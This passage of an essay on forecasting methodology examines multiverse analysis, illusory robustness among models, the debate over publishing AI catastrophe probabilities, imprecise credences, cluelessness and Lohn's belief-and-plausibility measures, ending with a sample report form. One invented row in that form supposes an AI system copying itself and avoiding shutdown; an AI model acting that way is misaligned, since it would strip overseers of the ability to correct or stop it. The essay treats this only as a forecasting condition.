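The first study behind the claim had 275 participants, and chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as its own only 1.2% of the time. To get that result, the researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, how to predict each woman's next period, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues took alternative choices from the same research team's other papers where they could. They found 120 consistent combinations of choices, and only 7 gave a result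 that was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The results of the second study, with 502 participants, were somewhat more robust. The effect on religiosity passed the threshold in 88 of 210 combinations, and the effects on social attitudes, voting and political donations passed in about half. Much of the variation came from one vague answer option on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". When the analysis counted women who chose that option as in a relationship, the effect on religiosity mostly disappeared. A clearer question would have removed this ambiguity and reduced the number of combinations from 210 to 70.

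Blind analysis would not have revealed this, because it still gives the result from only one combination. Steegen and colleagues therefore think a multiverse analysis is worth doing even when the original analysis was blind.

The foundation's analyst can do the same with four disputed inputs:

- the probability of catastrophe is 5%, MacAskill's 10%, or the 19% that four language models gave for a lower death toll;
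- the probability of transformative AI, if there is no catastrophe, is MacAskill's 33%, a middle figure of 60%, or Lifland's 80%;
- the probability of stagnation, if there is neither, is MacAskill's 58% or Lifland's 25%;
- preparedness is worth 10, 20 or 30 in a catastrophe.

These make 54 combinations, each with probabilities that add up to 1, and science wins in 10 of them.

| Probability of transformative AI, if no catastrophe | Combinations in which science wins |
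|---|---|
| 33% | 9 of 18 |
| 60% | 1 of 18 |
| 80% | 0 of 18 |

The decision depends more on the figure for AI than on the figure for stagnation, which the analyst worried about first. If AI is 80% likely to transform the economy, the foundation can stop arguing about how quickly ideas get harder to find, because preparedness is the best option in every combination on the list.

Science is the better choice in 10 of the 54 combinations (19%), but this share is not the probability that science is better. The share depends on which options the analyst listed, and adding a 20% option for transformative AI would raise it. Some combinations are also much more plausible than others.

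An analyst can steer the result of a multiverse analysis by adding or leaving out options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) proposes that outsiders help choose the options. The foundation could ask a few people who disagree about AI to write down their probability ranges before anyone calculates a result.

### When agreement is an illusion

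If science had won in all 54 combinations, the foundation might have taken this as strong evidence that science was the right choice. The biologist Richard Levins defended this kind of inference in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that every model simplifies the world in false ways, but if models with different simplifications give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any of the simplifications.

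The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) showed in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that the support several arguments give a conclusion depends on how independent they are. If three independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if all three rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all unsound is at least 10%, however many arguments relying on that assumption are added. Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for cases where several analyses seem to confirm one another but agree because they share an assumption.

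His example is a dispute over group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups survive and reproduce. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which implied that group selection would rarely matter. Yet in Wade's laboratory experiments on flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing selection among individuals.

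Wade found five assumptions that many of the models shared. Each model made at least three, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were biologically unrealistic, and each one separately made group selection look weaker. One, for example, was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although the difference in reproduction matters more.

The beetle experiments showed that the models' agreement was much weaker evidence than it had seemed, though laboratory results don't prove that group selection is common in nature. Some of the biologists who built the models were sympathetic to group selection, so bad faith doesn't explain the agreement. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking about groups as mere collections of individuals. Forecasters who have read the same few reports could share a similar habit without noticing.

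Leamer describes a simpler case where a room full of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers. Adding three more rooms of volunteers would halve the statistical error, but it would not reduce the error that comes from the rulers. A micrometer would give a more accurate answer.

Other philosophers doubt that agreement among models is evidence at all. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober see no clear reason to count agreement in favour of a result if all the models are false or nobody knows whether any of them is true. The agreement might reflect only what the models have in common. Orzack and Sober accept that a result must be true if every model in a set implies it and one of those models is known to be true, but scientists are seldom in that position.

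Margherita Harris argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021) that a later defence of Levins fails because it needs a kind of independence that models rarely have. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes this but argues that agreement between models can still raise confidence somewhat. It holds that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent of the others.

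Suppose an analyst starts with 50% credence in a conclusion, and each of three models is three times as likely to reach it if it is true as if it is false. If the models are independent and all reach the conclusion, their combined likelihood ratio is 27, and Bayes' rule raises the analyst's credence to 96%. If the second and third models just restate the first in different notation, the ratio is still 3 and the credence rises only to 75%. Models that share some assumptions should usually raise it to somewhere between these two figures.

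The foundation can partly avoid the dispute, because it doesn't need to infer which probabilities are true. If preparedness is the best option under every estimate a reasonable person could hold, then it is the best option under the most accurate of them, even if nobody knows which one that is. This is close to the case Orzack and Sober accept. The estimates needn't be independent, but their range must be wide enough to include the right one.

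The test can't show how much a conclusion depends on an assumption that every version shares. For example, all 54 combinations give science a payoff of zero in a catastrophe, but research might produce a vaccine that saves many people in a pandemic. If science were worth 5 in a catastrophe, with everything else as in the original table, the break-even probability of stagnation would fall from 31% to 26%. The analyst has to list the assumptions that all the versions share, including the zeros, and vary those too.

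## Whether to give numbers at all, and how to report them

Analysts must assign each future a probability before they can run tests like these. Some critics think nobody should assign one to an AI catastrophe, at least when governments will act on the number.

### The case against numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to companies. But they argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits what they may do, for example by stopping them from releasing an AI model for anyone to download. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor look for evidence for an AI extinction forecast in past cases, theory and judgement, and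 find none good enough.

Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because they have records of many similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to ruin farming worldwide, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would darken the sky. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain. That estimate relies on much weaker assumptions and has no bearing on whether people would keep control of AI.

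The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record can hide a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from their Brier scores which forecaster is better.

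The trillion figure is misleading because it depends on the two forecasting different events and on scores that mix rare events with common ones. Checking the 1% forecasts alone is much easier. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none happens, the 1% was probably too high, since the chance of that result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if 1% were right. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction from AI.

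They also think scoring rules encourage high figures, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. But 5% is also the forecaster's fair betting price, so the rule rewards the right answer.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suspects that people often exchange figures for P(doom), a nickname for the probability that AI causes a disaster, to make conversation or get attention. He also describes a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes or small computers would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, they would not have known what to build.

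The planners chose the wrong question, though they could have put a probability on the right one. People who estimate P(doom) often make the same mistake. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Suppose an analyst puts the risk at 12% without a particular law and 6% with it, and thinks governments have a two-in-three chance of passing it. The analyst's overall estimate is then 8%, but a minister who hears only that figure won't learn that the law would halve the risk.

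### Deciding without a number

A common reply to critics of numerical estimates is that every decision implies a probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. If it refuses because the disaster is too unlikely, it is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%.

This reply is correct but limited. The refusal implies only that the probability is below the break-even point, and it could be 0.09% or one in a billion. A government can often decide without a precise probability, as long as it can tell whether the probability is above or below break-even.

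Vaden Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, proposes a way to make decisions without probabilities. People suggest ideas, criticise them, and adopt the one that best survives, spending longer on important decisions. Good committees often work like this. But "that will almost never happen" is an obvious criticism of any plan for a rare disaster, and to judge how good that criticism is, the committee still has to judge how likely the disaster is.

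Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim compares two probabilities, and their essay offers no past cases or theory to support it, though they promise an argument later. Another reader objected to this and added that policies should also work well if the risk is high.

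If a forecast is unreliable, that is no reason to prefer a low number to a high one. A reading of 30°C on a broken thermometer doesn't show that the day is cold. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but treat reasons for underestimating it as out of scope, because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates. That is a defensible rule about who must justify themselves before a government limits freedom, but it doesn't settle how large the risk is.

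### What words hide

Replacing numbers with words can hide what people believe. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, Brigadier General David Gray said that by "fair" he had meant chances of "thirty to seventy". Writers usually take this to mean a 30% chance of success, though it could also describe a range. Kennedy could easily have read "fair" as better than even, and the invasion failed within days.

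In a milder example, MacAskill writes in his notes that he puts the risk from AI "a bit lower" than Ord does. Few readers would guess from that phrase that his figure is 3% and Ord's is 10%.

People can also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this shows that officials turn precise-looking figures back into vague impressions, and that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. But they could see how far they disagreed with Khan only because she gave a number. If she had just said she was optimistic, they might have thought she agreed with them.

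Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can reasonably give probabilities for one-off events, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. So the disagreement is mainly about how far people can rely on such probabilities.

### Giving a range

A forecaster can show that a number is weak by giving a range instead. The economist John Maynard Keynes denied in 1921 that people could give every probability a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. Modern philosophers who share his doubt often use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in a person's head. Each member has a precise credence and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person believes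 only what all the members agree on.

The table shows how three probability ranges for a catastrophe change after evidence that is 100 times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it is not.

| Range before the evidence | Range after it |
|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | 67% to 96% |
| 1% to 99% | 50% to 99.99% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The last row is an example of what philosophers call belief inertia. A committee member at 0% stays there whatever happens, and so does one at 100%, so no evidence could ever change the range "anything from 0% to 100%", however modest it sounds. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem. The second row shows how little an analyst may need to rule out to avoid it.

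Evidence can also make a range wider. Suppose you know nothing about a claim, so your range for it is 0% to 100%. A friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin. Before you see how it landed, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. If you then see the claim face up, you know the coin landed heads only if the claim is true, so your range for heads becomes 0% to 100%. The same happens if you see the denial.

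The main difficulty for a planner is that a wide range of probabilities may not show which option is better. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this with two bets on a coin that may be biased.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |

Bet A loses 10 on heads and gains 15 on tails, while bet B gains 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Anyone with a single credence in heads will want at least one of them, since A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. For someone whose range is 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet is anywhere from −10 to 15, and refusing it seems as reasonable as accepting it. But refusing both means giving up a certain gain of 5. Elga concluded that credences should be precise. Other philosophers replied that some rules for deciding with ranges do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in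 a correction. Planners can avoid this particular mistake by comparing whole plans instead of judging each measure separately.

Reporting a range has its own problems. An analyst who can't justify saying 8% rather than 9% will find it just as hard to justify a lower limit of 2% rather than 3%. There is also no strictly proper scoring rule for ranges, so nobody can reward honest ranges as the Brier score does honest probabilities. Bradley defends imprecise probabilities, but when he applied them to climate decisions in an earlier thesis, he called his conclusions "largely negative" because such decisions are difficult with any method.

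### Cluelessness

Some people doubt that anyone can estimate the distant effects of an action well enough to choose between plans. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates an easy version of this worry from a hard one.

Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which can change which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might become a dictator. But not helping her could lead to a dictator in the same way. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out when we compare the expected values of helping and not helping.

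The problem is harder when the reasons on each side don't mirror each other. Charity evaluators recommend malaria nets because the nets save children's lives, but saving those children also affects population size for generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and either effect could be larger than the direct benefit. Greaves sees no obvious way to weigh such different arguments, and being unsure is not a reason to give each side 50%.

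She considers the reply that a person should simply settle on a credence and act on it, and thinks it may be correct. She also explores imprecise credences. Suppose the foundation in the previous section has a range for stagnation that extends to both sides of the break-even probability, so that some committee members prefer science and others prefer preparedness. Greaves describes three rules it could follow:

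- A liberal rule permits a programme unless every member prefers an alternative, so it permits both.
- A restrictive rule forbids a programme if any member prefers an alternative, so it forbids both.
- A third rule makes it indeterminate whether either programme is permitted.

Greaves finds the third the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable, but it doesn't help the foundation decide what to fund. She is unsure how deep the problem is, because choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage these decisions. The foundation, which has to choose anyway, can do the same and report both the credence it used and how easily it could have settled on another.

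### A die with three hidden sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately from chance. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the evidence support a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | Only one side is known to have a star |
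| How far does the evidence leave a star possible? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two sides are known to be blank |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is the share of the die's faces that nobody has seen. Suppose someone turns the die over and finds one more star and two more blanks. Belief, Plausibility and probability are now all 2/6. The probability is still one third and the roll is as random as before, but all the faces are now known. Reporting only "one third" both times would leave out what was learned by turning the die over.

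The original one third also depends on the assumption that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden side a 50% chance of having a star would say 42%. Even with the extra measures, anyone who has to bet on the roll still needs to choose between such figures.

For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their certainty into three parts that add up to 1: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is then the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the sum of the evidence for and against. The table uses his illustrations for the worried group and the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, who started at 25% and 0.1% respectively.

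| Possible view | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Worried, with great ignorance | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.9985 |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5005 |

The two worried views have the same probability, though one assumes full knowledge and the other almost none. The second worried view and the sceptical view include the same small amount of evidence for a catastrophe, but differ in how much evidence they count against it and how much they assign to ignorance. Nobody knows which of these views the real forecasters held, because the study didn't include that question. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

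These are good questions and take little effort to ask, but the numbers are less convincing. The 25% in the second row comes entirely from the ratio of two tiny quantities, and few people could tell 0.0005 from 0.0015 by introspection.

### Whether these tools can be tuned

Lohn's own examples show that his method leaves the analyst a lot of room to tune the result. When two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, the analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen, and then choose a rule for combining the experts' judgments.

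| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so their combined support for one is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32. In the next two rows, the chance that both point to a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, the chance that both point away from one is 0.68, and the chance that they conflict is 0.29. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and divides 0.03 by the remaining 0.71. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have read the same evidence and interpret it differently, so it gives a figure between theirs.

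An analyst could report a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32 from the same two experts, depending on the rule used. Lohn admits the "strange and varied outcomes" of different rules are an important shortcoming. He also says policymakers should be as sceptical of these estimates as of probabilities.

Plausibility is especially easy to misuse because a lack of evidence is enough to raise it. Someone with no evidence about whether aliens will land, for example, would have to give a landing a Plausibility of 1. Lohn expects that Plausibility will sometimes be alarmingly high for AI and may lead to more aggressive policies. Reports should therefore always give Belief alongside Plausibility.

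Analysts can also tune ranges to favor the choice they want. Under Greaves's liberal rule, an analyst who wants to fund science can widen the range until one committee member prefers that option, then call the choice permissible. An analyst who prefers preparedness can use the same range and plan for its worst end. Analysts who use these tools should choose the decision rule and the method for combining experts' judgments before they see any results, as they would with ordinary probabilities.

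### A form of report

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing such an explanation. Supporters of numerical forecasts should want the same. The form below would fit on one page, and its example is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and date | Will a catastrophe kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, by the end of 2100? Answered on 1 December 2026 |
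| Number and range | 12%, with a range of 5% to 25% that the analyst thinks a well-informed person could defend |
| Main reasons | AI contributes 7 points, engineered pandemics 3 and everything else 2. The evidence on AI is the weakest |
| What would change it | 20% if an AI system copies itself and avoids shutdown by 2030, which is 20% likely, and 10% if none does |
| Deference | The analyst's own impression was 14%, lowered after reading a panel of experts who gave 10% |
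| First estimate and last | 15% in March and 12% now. One point came off for counting AI-made viruses twice, and two for deference |
| Interests | The analyst works for a charity that builds food stores and would benefit from a high figure |

The range needs an explanation because people use ranges to mean different things. Carlsmith got his range by trying low and high inputs, while Lifland's covered the estimates he might reach after more thought. A reader who compared the two widths would learn little about who was more confident.

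A reader can check some of the form without knowing anything about catastrophes. The contributions add up to 12%, and the weighted average of the possible later estimates is also 12%, since (0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 12%. Anyone pooling estimates can see from the deference entry that the 14% is the figure to use. The interests entry shows which of the analyst's choices to examine first, though it isn't an admission of bias.

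MacAskill already does part of this in his notes. He ranks his four futures from most to least likely before giving exact figures, so someone who distrusts the 35% for stagnation can still use the ranking. He also explains how his views differ from Ord's, though he doesn't say how far Ord's figures influenced his own.

### When a figure becomes an anchor

Ord's "one in six" is memorable and easy to repeat without mentioning its date, scope or uncertainty. The estimate is from 2020, before ChatGPT. It covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including some that would leave most people alive, and Ord stressed that it was very uncertain.

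A figure this well known can affect later estimates even when nobody means to defer to it. An analyst who starts from one in six and adjusts for a few disagreements with Ord will probably adjust too little, as people did after watching the wheel of fortune. If ten analysts do this, their answers will cluster around Ord's and seem to confirm his. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tournament's published medians will have the same effect, especially if organisers reward future forecasters for predicting one another's answers. The estimates could then move closer together without any new evidence.

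Keeping new estimates private wouldn't solve this, because the old ones would still circulate and readers would have no new ones to compare them with. People who quote an estimate would help more by including its date, definition and range. The invented analyst's 12% would then appear as "12%, with a range of 5% to 25%, for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, as of December 2026". Readers would remember this less easily than "one in six", but they would be much less likely to mistake it for a measurement.
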